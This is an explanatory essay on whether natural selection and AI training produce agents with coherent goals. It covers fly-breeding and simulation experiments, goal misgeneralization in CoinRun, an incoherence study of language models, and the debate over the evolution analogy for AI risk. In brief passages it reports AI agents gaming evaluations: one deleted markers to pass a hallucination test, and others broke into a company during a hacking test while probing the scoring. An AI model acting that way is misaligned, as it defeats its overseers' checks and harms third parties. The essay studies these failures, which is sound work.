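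Genetic studies have found selection of this kind on education. In 2017 Augustine Kong and colleagues studied a score that combines many genetic variants associated with staying longer in education. Icelanders with higher scores had fewer children and had them later. Among people born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade, a rate of one standard deviation per thousand years. The score captures only part of the genetic influence on education, so the real decline may be two or three times as fast. Jonathan Beauchamp estimated in 2016 that selection in the United States was reducing education by about six weeks per generation, but the growth of schooling far outweighed this.

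These studies identify genes associated with larger families, but those genes need not make people want children. In 2023 Iain Mathieson and colleagues compared 785,604 people of European ancestry and found 43 regions of the genome associated with having more children or with having none. Many of these regions affect the timing of puberty, sex hormones or the age of menopause. A gene that made people careless with contraception would spread as readily as one that made them want a big family. Selection on modern humans may therefore be producing new proxies, and nobody has shown that it is bringing people closer to wanting fitness itself.

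Measuring selection also takes care, because having children early is not always an advantage. Goodman and colleagues note that in a shrinking population, a family line that reproduces quickly may only shrink faster. If each woman has 0.8 daughters on average, a line with 25-year generations falls to 7% of its original size in 300 years, and a line with 30-year generations falls to 11%. Starting early helps when it leads to more children in total, or when the population is growing.

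### What parents seem to want

Low fertility is strong evidence that people's goals do not match the selection criterion. Lack of knowledge might explain why other animals do not maximize their fitness, but it does not explain low human fertility. Biologists have understood inclusive fitness since 1964 and still do not have as many children as they can. A man could have dozens of children with little effort by donating sperm, but few men try.

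It is much harder to tell from these studies whether people have clear goals. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that human psychology may maximize wealth at the expense of fertility. If so, parents might be clear-cut agents with the wrong goal. But the Swedish figures do not fit the simplest version, in which parents maximize the total income of their descendants. Children from families of seven or more grew up to have incomes only about 0.2 standard deviations lower than children from families of one or two. If a standard deviation is half the average income, the difference is about 10%, so seven children would together earn more than three times as much as two. Parents who stop at two seem to care more about how well each child does, or about what they would have to give up themselves, than about total income.

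An agent can care about all of these things and still be clear-cut, provided it trades them off at steady rates. Family size is poor evidence of whether people do this, because most people make decisions about it only a few times in their lives. Averages are even less informative, since a town where half the couples want no children and half want four looks the same as one where every couple wants two. People who end up with fewer children than they wanted might be inconsistent, postponing a family each year for reasons they later regret. They might also have taken a reasonable risk by putting their careers first, or not known how quickly fertility declines with age.

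To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to follow the same people as their circumstances changed. If an inheritance led a couple to have a third child, and an equally large bonus at work did not, no fixed exchange rate between money and children would explain both decisions, unless the bonus had also changed what the couple expected from their jobs. Counts of children and grandchildren cannot provide this evidence. They also cannot show whether stronger selection would have made people more consistent, because families in most of Europe have been limiting births for only four or five generations, too short a time for selection to have had much effect.

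## Experiments in which the selection itself is varied

Human generations are too long for researchers to watch selection change how people make choices, but fruit flies can breed every two weeks. They can decide what to select for in the flies, continue for dozens of generations, and compare the result with a population kept without that selection. Simulations and neural network training allow similar but faster experiments.

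Such experiments can in principle separate the limited-selection explanation from the structural one if researchers also test how consistently their subjects choose in unfamiliar situations. Most researchers have measured their subjects' performance rather than their consistency.

### Breeding flies for memory

In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) kept flies for 51 generations under conditions that favored memory. Kawecki describes the procedure in a later review, *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*. In every generation, the researchers gave females two surfaces to lay eggs on, one made with orange juice and the other with pineapple juice. One of them contained quinine, which tastes bitter to flies but has no smell. Three hours later, the researchers put in fresh surfaces without quinine. Flies that remembered which fruit had been bitter would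 keep avoiding it, and the researchers bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the other fruit.

They also switched the good fruit between generations. If orange had always been the good one, selection could have produced flies that preferred orange from birth and learned nothing.

Their learning score is the difference between two groups of flies in the proportion of eggs laid on orange. If flies trained to avoid pineapple lay 65% of their eggs on orange, and flies trained to avoid orange lay 35% there, the score is 0.3. A fly with that score lays 65% of its eggs where they count toward the next generation, while a fly that remembers nothing lays 50% there, so the first leaves 30% more offspring. That advantage is 3,000 times the smallest that selection can reliably favour in a population with an effective size of 10,000. The experiment therefore selected for memory very strongly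 and directly.

Neither the original population nor control populations kept without the selection showed detectable learning in this test. Within two dozen generations, all the selected populations learned well. The control flies could also learn, and they reached similar scores after enough training. But the selected flies learned faster and still showed the effect of training after three hours, whereas the controls had lost most of it after one.

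Kawecki's group then tested the flies on a task that none of their ancestors had faced. They put about 50 flies in a tube and blew an odour through it for 30 seconds while shaking the tube violently every five seconds. A second odour followed without shaking. The flies then had 30 seconds to choose between the two odours in a T-shaped maze. The selected flies learned to avoid the odour paired with shaking substantially better than the controls did. They also remembered it better after 24 hours, though selection had required them to remember for only about six. Kawecki concludes that selection had improved a fairly general ability to learn from unpleasant experiences.

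This result goes against a simple version of the structural explanation, in which selection on one narrow task produces a mechanism for that task alone. But selection probably left the flies' goals much the same. Control flies also avoid bitter food and shaking, and a better memory would help an animal with one clear goal as much as an animal with many conflicting drives. To see whether selection had made the flies more consistent, researchers would have to give them choices that trade one good against another, as in the three-option tests used on jays and bees.

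The flies' better memory also had drawbacks. Their larvae competed less well for food, and the adults died younger. The tradeoff appears in the other direction too. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies from long-lived lines learned almost 40% less well when young, though the difference disappeared with age. So wild flies may learn slowly because selection has already favored a compromise between learning and survival. If so, more selection of the same kind would not improve their learning, and a defender of the limited-selection explanation could not attribute the flies' poor memory to weak selection.

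Two other experiments varied the strength of selection on a male skill. Male flies waste time courting females that are not ready to mate, and they learn from experience to recognise them. Kawecki describes a 2002 study by Reif and colleagues in which the sexes had two weeks of contact per generation in some populations and only 18 hours in others. After 21 generations, males from the two-week populations were better at the task. The New York Times (2014) reported on an experiment by Brian Hollis and Kawecki that compared males from polygamous lines with males from monogamous lines, where males did not have to compete for mates. They put males in a vial with one receptive female and five unreceptive ones for an hour. The polygamous males soon found the receptive female, while the monogamous males kept courting the others.

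Stronger selection therefore made males better at the task it rewarded, as both explanations predict. Selection can also fail to improve the behaviour it targets. In 2008 Kawecki and a colleague tried to breed flies directly for avoiding an odour that had been paired with shaking, and the flies did not improve.

### Cues that flies can rely on

Animals learn some associations much more easily than others. Rats readily connect a taste with later sickness, and a light or sound with an electric shock, but they have trouble connecting a light with sickness. Psychologists call this prepared learning. Dunlap and Stephens (2014), in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, asked what kind of environment would produce it.

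The idea was that selection should favour learning from cues that have been reliable. Suppose a fly tastes something bitter on one of two surfaces. When it later lays its eggs, smell still identifies the bad surface nine times out of ten, but colour does so only half the time. A fly that learns only from smell will put 90% of its eggs on the good surface, and one that learns only from colour will put 50% there. A fly that follows each cue half the time will put 70% there, so it will have fewer surviving offspring than the one that learns only from smell, even though it has learned more.

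Dunlap and Stephens paired the bitter taste with colour or with odour for dozens of generations of flies and varied how reliable each pairing was. The flies became better at learning from the kind of cue that had been reliable for their ancestors. According to *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of what animals know from birth, the results supported the idea that the reliability of past associations shapes what a species learns.

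This experiment varied the situations in which selection acted, and produced a better-tuned set of rules. That is compatible with the more general improvement in Kawecki's flies. His flies learned from smells in both of their tasks, although the particular smells, the punishment and the behaviour differed between the tasks. They also lost nothing by learning about other things, whereas flies in the reliability experiment lost eggs whenever they followed the wrong cue. Selection for general learning may therefore need an environment in which the useful cue keeps changing, so that no specialist does well for long.

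An environment like that would be a good test of the limited-selection explanation, because variety should favour a single goal over a list of responses. Researchers could then move the flies to an unfamiliar environment and compare them with specialists. Existing evolved flies may not be available. The laboratory behind Cognition on the Wing's *Experimental evolution of cognition* used its evolved populations to study how learning generalizes and what it costs, but lost them when the pandemic closed the laboratory.

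### Simulated creatures that inherit goals

Researchers can read the goals of simulated creatures directly, which is hard to do with flies. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether creatures could learn when natural selection was the only feedback. Ackley later told Kevin Kelly, for the "Artificial Evolution" chapter of *Out of Control*, that he had looked for the least informative teacher possible and found that it was death.

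Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, describe the simulation, in which creatures move around a grid that contains food, predators and hiding places. Each creature has two small neural networks. The evaluation network scores the creature's present situation and never changes during the creature's life. The action network chooses the next move and changes with experience. A creature inherits the evaluation network and the starting state of the action network, with occasional mutations. Nobody assigns the creatures a fitness score. They die if they run out of energy or a predator catches them, and reproduce if they store enough energy.

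After each move, the creature compares its new score with the previous one. It becomes more likely to repeat the move in similar circumstances if the score rose, and less likely if it fell. Suppose a creature inherits a positive weight for plants to the east. In one version of the world, a plant four squares away registers as 0.5 and a plant three squares away as 0.67, so moving east raises the score and the creature learns to approach plants. A creature with a negative weight would learn to move away from food and would probably starve before it reproduced, so selection acts on inherited goals through the behaviour that creatures learn from them.

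Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest. Populations that could only learn came close behind, and populations that could only evolve did much worse. Ackley and Littman published no statistics and few of their settings, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the world for *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and ran 4,000 trials of each version. A trial ended when every creature was dead or after 2,000 steps. They also tested creatures that had short lists of if-then rules instead of the two networks.

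| Type of creature | Average survival with neural networks (steps) | Average survival with rule lists (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Learns and evolves | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Only learns | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Only evolves | 837 | 1,013 |
| Neither learns nor evolves | 905 | not run |

Creatures that moved at random lasted 864 steps. Adding evolution to learning lengthened survival by 6% for the neural networks and 11% for the rule lists. Neural creatures that evolved but did not learn did worse than those that moved at random. The order of the first three rows matches the original, but the benefit of evolved goals is small. The 2,000-step limit may be too short for evolution to achieve much.

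The most interesting result for agency came from Ackley and Littman's longer runs, where they looked at the genes connected with approaching food. In early generations, the part of the evaluation network that scored nearness to food stayed nearly the same across the population, while the starting action networks varied. Later the pattern reversed, with creatures approaching food from birth and the evaluation genes beginning to vary. They concluded that the inherited goal had first taught the behaviour, and that inherited behaviour had then made the goal unnecessary.

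Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan used a simpler model to show why learning can lead to inherited behaviour. Their networks have 20 connections, and only one of the 1,048,576 possible settings works. A network that inherits ten correct connections, and can set the other ten by guessing, has a 62% chance of finding the solution in 1,000 guesses. One that inherits fifteen will usually find it in a few dozen. Selection can therefore favour each additional correct connection, whereas without learning a nearly correct network would be no fitter than a useless one.

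In a stable world, then, continued selection replaced a goal with a habit, which is evidence against the idea that long selection always makes goals clearer. Once the habit is established, mutations that spoil the goal do little harm, so they can accumulate, and a creature that moved to a world with different food might learn the wrong things. But Mitchell and Forrest point out that nobody had fully analysed the effect or measured its strength. A changing world should preserve the goals, because fixed habits would keep becoming outdated. The simulation supports the view that variety in the environment matters more than the amount of selection.

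### Efficient search for the wrong thing

Ackley and Littman also made selection more direct. In a separate simulation of about a million programs, they let programs pass on improvements made during their lives, which is called Lamarckian evolution. Biological evolution doesn't work this way, so a blacksmith's children don't inherit his strong arms. On hard problems, Lamarckian evolution found solutions almost twice as good as those found by ordinary selection. The programs got better at solving problems, but the researchers had fixed the goal, so the result provides no evidence about whether the programs' own goals became clearer.

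Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare such processes mathematically. They start from Brennan and Lo's model, in which a whole population shares the same weather and the fastest-growing lineage picks each action as often as that action succeeds. The loss from picking action A with probability f when it succeeds with probability p is

R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

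R is the difference in average logarithmic growth per generation between the best lineage and the actual one. If action A used to succeed 40% of the time and now succeeds 60% of the time, a lineage that still picks it 40% of the time has an R of 0.081, so its average growth factor per generation is about 8% smaller than the best lineage's.

Lo and Zhao let one individual in 10,000 start with the new best behaviour and the rest with the old one. In the ordinary version, only differences in reproduction can change the population. In the Lamarckian version, the badly adapted lineage also learns, closing a tenth of the gap between its behaviour and the new best in each generation and passing on the result. In the third, "agent-directed" version, each generation first tries variants of its behaviour. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to half, and an evaluator picks the best before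 learning begins.

| Process | Generations to remove 99% of the loss |
|---|---|
| Selection only | 145 |
| Selection and inherited learning | 22 |
| Search with one variant per generation | 6.2 |
| Search with ten variants per generation | 3.9 |

They then gave the evaluator the wrong target. The agents approached it as quickly as they had the right one, and trying more variants only got them there sooner. They kept improving by the evaluator's measure, but their true loss never fell to zero.

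Selection on real reproduction can still correct the population, because the rare lineage with the right behaviour grows faster, but the correction is slow when the target is nearly right. Suppose again that the right lineage starts at one in 10,000 and that the best probability of picking A is 60%. Lo and Zhao's formula then gives roughly the following results for different targets.

| Evaluator's target | Growth lost per generation | Generations until the right lineage is half the population |
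|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 460 |
| 55% | 0.5% | 1,800 |
| 58% | 0.08% | 11,200 |

With the same search settings and one variant per generation, the agents would close 99% of the distance to the wrong target in about eleven generations. The correction also requires at least one agent to have the right behaviour at the start. Otherwise the population stays at the wrong target forever, because the model has no mutation.

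The model varies how strong the search is and whether it selects for real success. A strong search for the wrong target produces agents that are consistent and mistaken, like the imaginary creature that wanted only sweetness. But the model can't show that search makes agents consistent, because every agent in it has a single target from the beginning. Lo and Zhao also describe a real case of a mistaken evaluator. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code, one agent got a perfect score on a test meant to detect made-up tool use by deleting the markers the test relied on.

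### A coin at the end of the level

Developers can vary the situations in which they train a neural network, and a 2022 experiment shows why this matters. Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. The researchers called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one it was trained on.

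More training on the same levels would not have solved the problem, because going to the right and going to the coin earned the same reward on every level. Placing the coin at random in some training levels reduced the error. Strong, direct training can therefore fail to determine which goal an agent will pursue, and more varied training can help determine it.

The agents may have had a clear goal of reaching the end of the level, or just a habit of moving right. A level with the character starting in the middle and the end on the left would distinguish the two. An agent with the goal of reaching the end would move left, if it could see where the end was.

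### Whether larger models make more consistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how far AI models' errors come from consistent pursuit of the wrong thing. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times in most of their tests. They then split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. The researchers define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

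They used several versions of this calculation. The simplest treats each answer as a set of probabilities and sums the squared differences. For a question with one right answer and one tempting wrong answer, it gives these values.

| Answers in ten tries | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten wrong | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Six right, four wrong | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |
| Nine right, one wrong | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

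The model in the last row gives the same answer nine times out of ten, and most people would call it more consistent than the model in the row above. Its error-incoherence is higher, though, because little of its error is systematic. In this simple case, error-incoherence equals the share of right answers, unless every answer is right. The measure therefore describes the kind of errors a model makes rather than how erratic its behaviour is overall, and it can rise because the model has improved.

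Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that models reasoned about for longer. Those questions are usually harder, so they also compared long and short answers to the same question. The long answers had higher error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate. This is their strongest result, because a difference in accuracy can't explain it.

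The results for size were mixed. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, were less incoherent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers call this trend noisy. Part of that rise may come from the arithmetic in the table, because accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. Size is only a rough substitute for the strength of selection, since a larger model can absorb more from its training even if the training rewards the same things in the same way. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

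One of their experiments comes closer to testing selection itself. They generated examples of a simple program finding the lowest point of a curved surface step by step, and trained networks of different sizes to imitate it. The networks then had to find the lowest point themselves, starting each step from where their last one ended. Larger networks did better, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did, meaning that the networks learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

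This looks like evidence for the structural explanation, since the networks had one simple objective and still became relatively more erratic with size. But the training rewarded each network for predicting the next step from a position on a correct path, so it never trained a network to recover from its own mistakes. A defender of the limited-selection explanation would expect less variance if the training rewarded the network for the point it finally reached, and the experiment doesn't rule this out.

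Hägele and colleagues offer a more general argument for expecting incoherence. A language model produces each word or action from what came before, and very few such systems steadily pursue one fixed objective, so making a model do so should take considerable effort. Rarity alone is weak evidence for this, because very few of all possible systems can do arithmetic either, yet training produces ones that can. The strength of the argument depends on whether training rewards steady pursuit of an objective, which is the question at issue.

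Their second argument is more persuasive. Small errors add up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. In the six-right, four-wrong example, averaging eight answers would reduce the variance from 0.48 to 0.06 and the error-incoherence from 60% to 16%. An agent acting in the world often can't average over several attempts, because it can't undo an action and try again. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

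The paper also includes a survey in which different groups of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known people and organisations. Higher rankings for intelligence from one group went with lower rankings for coherence from another. This may reflect how the observers judge coherence more than how agentic the subjects are. An ant that carries food all day looks more single-minded than a politician, even if the politician has one ambition that requires many different actions.

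These measurements cover tasks with a known right answer, where the researchers believe that training rewarded roughly what its designers intended. Hägele and colleagues worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, systematic error will dominate as models become more capable, because the other sources of error shrink. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

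## Whether the lesson carries over to trained AI systems

Developers train an AI system by choosing a selection criterion, such as predicting the next word of a text or earning high ratings, and using gradient descent to adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it scores better. They do not specify its behaviour or goals directly. Evolution is the only other process known to have produced general intelligence, so writers on AI risk often use it to forecast what goals trained systems will have. Their critics think the two processes have too little in common for this.

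### From an analogy to an argument

The comparison owes its technical form to Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguish between what a process built a system to do and what the system itself searches for. A bottle cap keeps water in because a designer looked for a shape that would, but the cap looks for nothing. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective it represents. Training may produce such a network, and then there are two objectives:

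θ* = the θ that maximizes E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = the π that maximizes E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, π for its behaviour and E for an average over the situations in training. Training picks the weights whose behaviour scores best on the selection criterion, O_base, while the network picks its behaviour by its own objective, O_mesa. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and training rewards light. A network whose objective is light and one whose objective is button presses will both press as often as they can, so they score equally well.

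Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an example from outside computing. Plants run heuristics that selection favoured. Humans also search for plans, and they judge those plans by objectives that don't include spreading their genes. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny, and they offer it as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". An existence proof shows that a system's goal can differ from the criterion it was selected by, but not how often this happens.

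Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a much stronger conclusion from the comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The comparison appears in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For", according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. In his review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases their argument as saying that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind does little to predict what it will want in other conditions, since nobody could easily have predicted that people would want ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small gap between what people pursued and what helped them grew large once they could invent fast food. He expects the helpfulness of present AI systems to fail in a similar way.

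This argument assumes that evolution selected for one thing, that humans came to want other things, that the gap widened as humans became more capable, and that AI training resembles evolution in the ways that matter. Critics have disputed each assumption.

The prediction of disaster also depends on AI systems pursuing their unintended goals consistently and intensely, and evolution supports this premise least. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system with internal search will have a coherent objective, but admit that nobody knows whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, replying to Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), takes the concern about alien goals seriously. He is less worried than they are because he thinks developers don't need to build systems with long-term goals that would have to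 be safe under extreme optimization.

### Whether evolution selected for one thing

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not a target of selection. Dark peppered moths became more common when soot blackened English cities, because birds overlooked them, and pale ones became more common when the air cleared. Selection increased fitness both times but favoured opposite colours. He thinks selection likewise gave humans many desires at different times, including desires for sex, children and food, and that people still have them. He cites a 2022 survey in which 22% of respondents neither had nor wanted children, while the other 78% had or wanted them. Foragers also limited their families by infanticide long before modern contraception. If he is right, human goals have survived an enormous change in surroundings,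 and an AI system that developers consistently train towards one thing might keep its goal even better.

Commenters answered that reinforcement learning also rewards different behaviour at different times. For example, AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go partly by playing itself, might win with a trick until every version of the program learned to counter it. Sotala replied that winning at Go always meant the same thing, so training kept shaping the program in one direction.

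This dispute is partly about which description to use, since "leaves more descendants" fits every generation of moths as well as "wins" fits every game of Go. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist remarks that one could equally say that farmers breed cows for fitness, because the cows that give the most milk have the most calves. People say "for milk" because it tells them what the next generation will be like. By that standard, Sotala's list of desires describes what selection did to humans better than "fitness" does.

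His optimism about AI needs more than this, because developers may not know which traits their training favours. The pessimist in the dialogue mentions breeders who selected insects for small groups and got insects that ate larvae. Others selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop and got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay fewer. Modern AI training is also less like Go than Sotala's example suggests. Developers may train one network to predict text, then to please human raters, then to write programs that pass tests. If shifting criteria give a mind many goals, such a network could end up with several goals, each close to something that training rewarded, and no fixed way of trading them off.

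### Whether humans are a success

Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), accepts that evolution selected for fitness and argues that it succeeded. He measures success by the number of copies of a species' genes, and estimates that humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical species of great ape. He adds that if intelligence usually led creatures to stop reproducing, archaeologists might have found the ruins of intelligent dinosaurs. He is responding to an essay by Soares, who pointed out that humans invented condoms and did not start eating and mating for their genes' sake once they could reason about their genes. Cannell thinks Soares is criticizing a detail of the design and ignoring the score.

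A commenter replied that selection within a species favours genes that become more common than their rivals, whatever happens to total numbers. In the helping game, a type can take over while the whole population does worse. Cannell answered that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure.

Cannell continued the argument with a pseudonymous opponent, TekhneMakre, in the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). TekhneMakre's main point is that people knowingly pass up chances to spread their genes, such as donating sperm. TekhneMakre attributes the growth in human numbers to technology, which helps with almost any goal. A miser and a philanthropist may both begin by earning a fortune, so one cannot tell them apart by their early careers. To find out what people want, TekhneMakre would look at what they do when they no longer need to gather power. Cannell objects that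 it is circular to count a future collapse in human numbers as evidence. TekhneMakre replies that people's present intentions are already evidence, since many people dislike the idea of a world populated by copies of themselves.

Cannell and TekhneMakre are largely answering different questions. Population counts measure how well humans have done so far by the selection criterion, but it is forgone chances that show what people are aiming at. TekhneMakre came to think "misaligned" was the wrong word, because evolution is not an agent and has no goals for humans to frustrate. He calls humans "selection-misaligned", meaning that selection shaped them by one criterion and they pursue another. He reserves "values-misaligned" for an agent that another agent made and whose goals override its maker's. An AI system could be misaligned in both ways.

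Cannell's good news also depends on a large population, which he argues can do well by the criterion even if nearly every member ignores it, because individual differences average out. He concedes that this would not help if one AI system suddenly took over the world, which he compares to a single medieval person doing so by magic. He puts the chance that such a person's world would still score reasonably well on fitness at 50% to 90%, which he says leaves a high risk of doom. His argument also gives little evidence about whether selection produces clear-cut agents, since a species can multiply without any of its members having one clear goal.

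### Whether training works like evolution

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objects that gradient descent adjusts the mind itself, while evolution changes only genes. Each brain then learns for a lifetime from built-in reward signals such as pain and the taste of sugar. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in its first twenty years, before natural selection makes one small change to the species' genes.

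Pope therefore thinks modern people are a poor example of a trained system that behaves badly in new conditions. A child who grows up near an ice cream shop learns to like ice cream by eating it, so the child has a new brain, trained by the same built-in rewards as our ancestors' brains but in different surroundings. Pope says that to repeat evolution's result, developers would have to build a learner whose rewards are not defined in terms of human values, give it about a billion times as much optimization as the process that designed it, and leave it unsupervised.

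Pope also offers an explanation for the sudden growth of human abilities, which Soares expects AI to repeat. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. If people pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learn, each generation adds the equivalent of about 120,000 brain updates to a common store, while going through only one round of selection. Pope argues that AI developers have no such waste left to eliminate. He thinks fast progress could still come from AI systems doing AI research, but that we can learn nothing from evolution about how that would go.

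Pope's description of evolution is right, and it considerably weakens the book's argument. Cannell similarly compares a genome to the short program that sets up a network and its learning rule, and evolution to the whole field of AI research. Training a network would then resemble a human lifetime. But the mismatch remains when the comparison moves to a lifetime. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith notes that many people would refuse a machine that gave them endless pleasure, so human brains don't simply pursue the rewards that train them either.

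One critic, writing in 2026, accepts only that selecting by a criterion can produce things that don't aim to maximize it. A genome could hardly guarantee that every adult will hold some abstract goal in every environment, the critic argues, so evolution's failure to do this is little evidence about training. The critic compares relying on evolution now to estimating the deaths in a particular war from the average of past wars when reports from the war itself are available. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, also objects that they offer an analogy instead of a theory that data could refute.

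A commenter on the 2026 criticism answered that the argument never depended on evolution. We can't tell how a system works just because it scores well on a criterion, so we can't safely infer what it will do elsewhere. The lamp and button examples show this without any biology, and the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin showed it in practice. This reply defends the weak conclusion, but it leaves the stronger one, that trained systems will usually end up with very different goals, without support from evolution. The comparison can still help us ask how each difference between evolution and training would affect a system's goals.

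### Genomes and weights

A network with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2 terabytes, about 2,700 times what the human genome can store, and training sets every weight directly. Hubinger and colleagues call the genome an information funnel and think its limited capacity may have favoured brains that search for solutions, because a search procedure takes less information to specify than a long list of responses.

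They explain this with mazes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each maze has 1,000 two-way forks. A list of the correct turns takes 125 bytes for one maze and 125 kilobytes for 1,000 mazes. A program that searches for the exit of any maze might take 500 bytes. The list is shorter for one maze, but for 1,000 mazes the program is 250 times shorter. Unlike the list, the program also has a clear goal, which is to reach the exit.

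Larger networks should have less clear goals, if size has any effect, because they can store many separate responses. The effect may be small, because networks tend to find simple solutions even without a tight limit on size, and with varied training, storing separate responses takes up a lot of capacity in any network.

Early humans could not observe DNA, so aiming to spread their genes would have required an inborn model of genetics, whereas hunger and pain relate directly to what the senses detect. A large network has room to represent a complicated training criterion and can learn about it from its data, so its goals could closely match that criterion. But that possibility does not make matching goals more likely than other goals that earn the same reward.

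### Noise and slack

Training on text is much less noisy than natural selection, because every word gives a correction and gradient descent averages over many of them. Reinforcement learning on long tasks is closer to the situation of wild animals, whose number of offspring depends mostly on luck. An agent may take hundreds of steps to write a program and then learn only whether it passed. If a bad habit lowers the chance of success from 50.1% to 50%, detecting the difference by the usual standards of a medical trial would take about 3.9 million attempts with the habit and as many without it. The average training update against the habit is just as small compared with the noise, although training does not run that test.

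Carlsmith uses "slack" for how far a training process lets behaviour fall short of the maximum reward. A process with little slack is like a firm that fires anyone whose profits fall behind, while one with a lot is like a firm that keeps employees who only occasionally bring in money. He thinks evolution has left humans a great deal of slack, and that training on text currently leaves less than reinforcement learning does.

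Suppose developers reward a network for collecting gold coins, and it learns to pursue gold objects in general. If some training levels contain gold cupcakes, it will waste time on them, and training with little noise will weaken the broader goal. Such training should also weaken other drives, such as curiosity, whenever they lower reward. So less noise should push systems towards clearer goals, as the limited-selection explanation predicts, but only by removing inconsistencies that lower reward.

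Stronger selection does much less to bring goals closer to the criterion. If the only gold things in training are coins, a network that wants gold things in general will score as well as one that wants only coins, however little slack there is. Developers have to vary the situations, as in CoinRun, and Hubinger and colleagues point out how quickly this task grows. If training reaches objectives with shorter descriptions more easily, developers must distinguish the intended objective from every one with a shorter description. There are 1,023 possible descriptions shorter than 10 bits and more than a million shorter than 20, though many of these may describe nothing sensible.

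### Direct and indirect updates

Gradient descent can correct a model's choice of a single word, while natural selection cannot correct a single choice an organism makes. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* argues that this is why human drives look so odd. When the only feedback is how many copies of a gene there are, many strange drives can succeed, and accidents of the ancestral environment determine which ones evolve. Billions of examples of the right output leave far fewer possibilities. This is the best reason to expect trained systems to match their training criterion more closely than humans match fitness, at least in situations like those in training.

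Direct feedback probably doesn't make a network's goals clearer, and may make them less clear. Each adjustment to a weight improves the network's output given all its other weights, so training can handle many situations through many small changes. Selection can't do this through genes, which is why Robson expects it to give animals fixed values instead. A network that receives detailed corrections needs such values less. Training that rewards only the final result of a long task gives less direct feedback and leaves the network to find its own methods, so it should favour goals more.

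Gradient descent and evolution both build by small steps, each of which usually has to be an improvement. This similarity could matter more than directness. Carlsmith suggests that the need for stepwise improvement keeps evolution away from some designs, perhaps including wheels. An internal search procedure may also be hard to reach because, as Hubinger and colleagues note, it might bring no benefit until much of it is in place. Tooby and Cosmides expect untidy minds for much the same reason.

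Training may not have this limit. Carlsmith cites work by Chris Mingard and collaborators, who found that in some settings gradient descent produces roughly the networks one would get by drawing networks at random until one fit the training data. If that holds for large AI systems, the order in which training builds a network's parts hardly matters, and one of the best structural explanations for why animals are messy agents would not apply to these systems. Carlsmith guesses that the order does matter.

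### Knowing the criterion

Ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive fitness, but a language model reads about human instructions, ratings and the training of AI systems before developers start to reward it for following instructions or earning ratings. Training could therefore attach the model's motives to a concept it already has. Having the concept removes one of the main obstacles to a close match between the model's goal and the training criterion, but Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways for a system to take in the criterion. The criterion may become the system's goal, or the system may learn about it while keeping the goal it already had.

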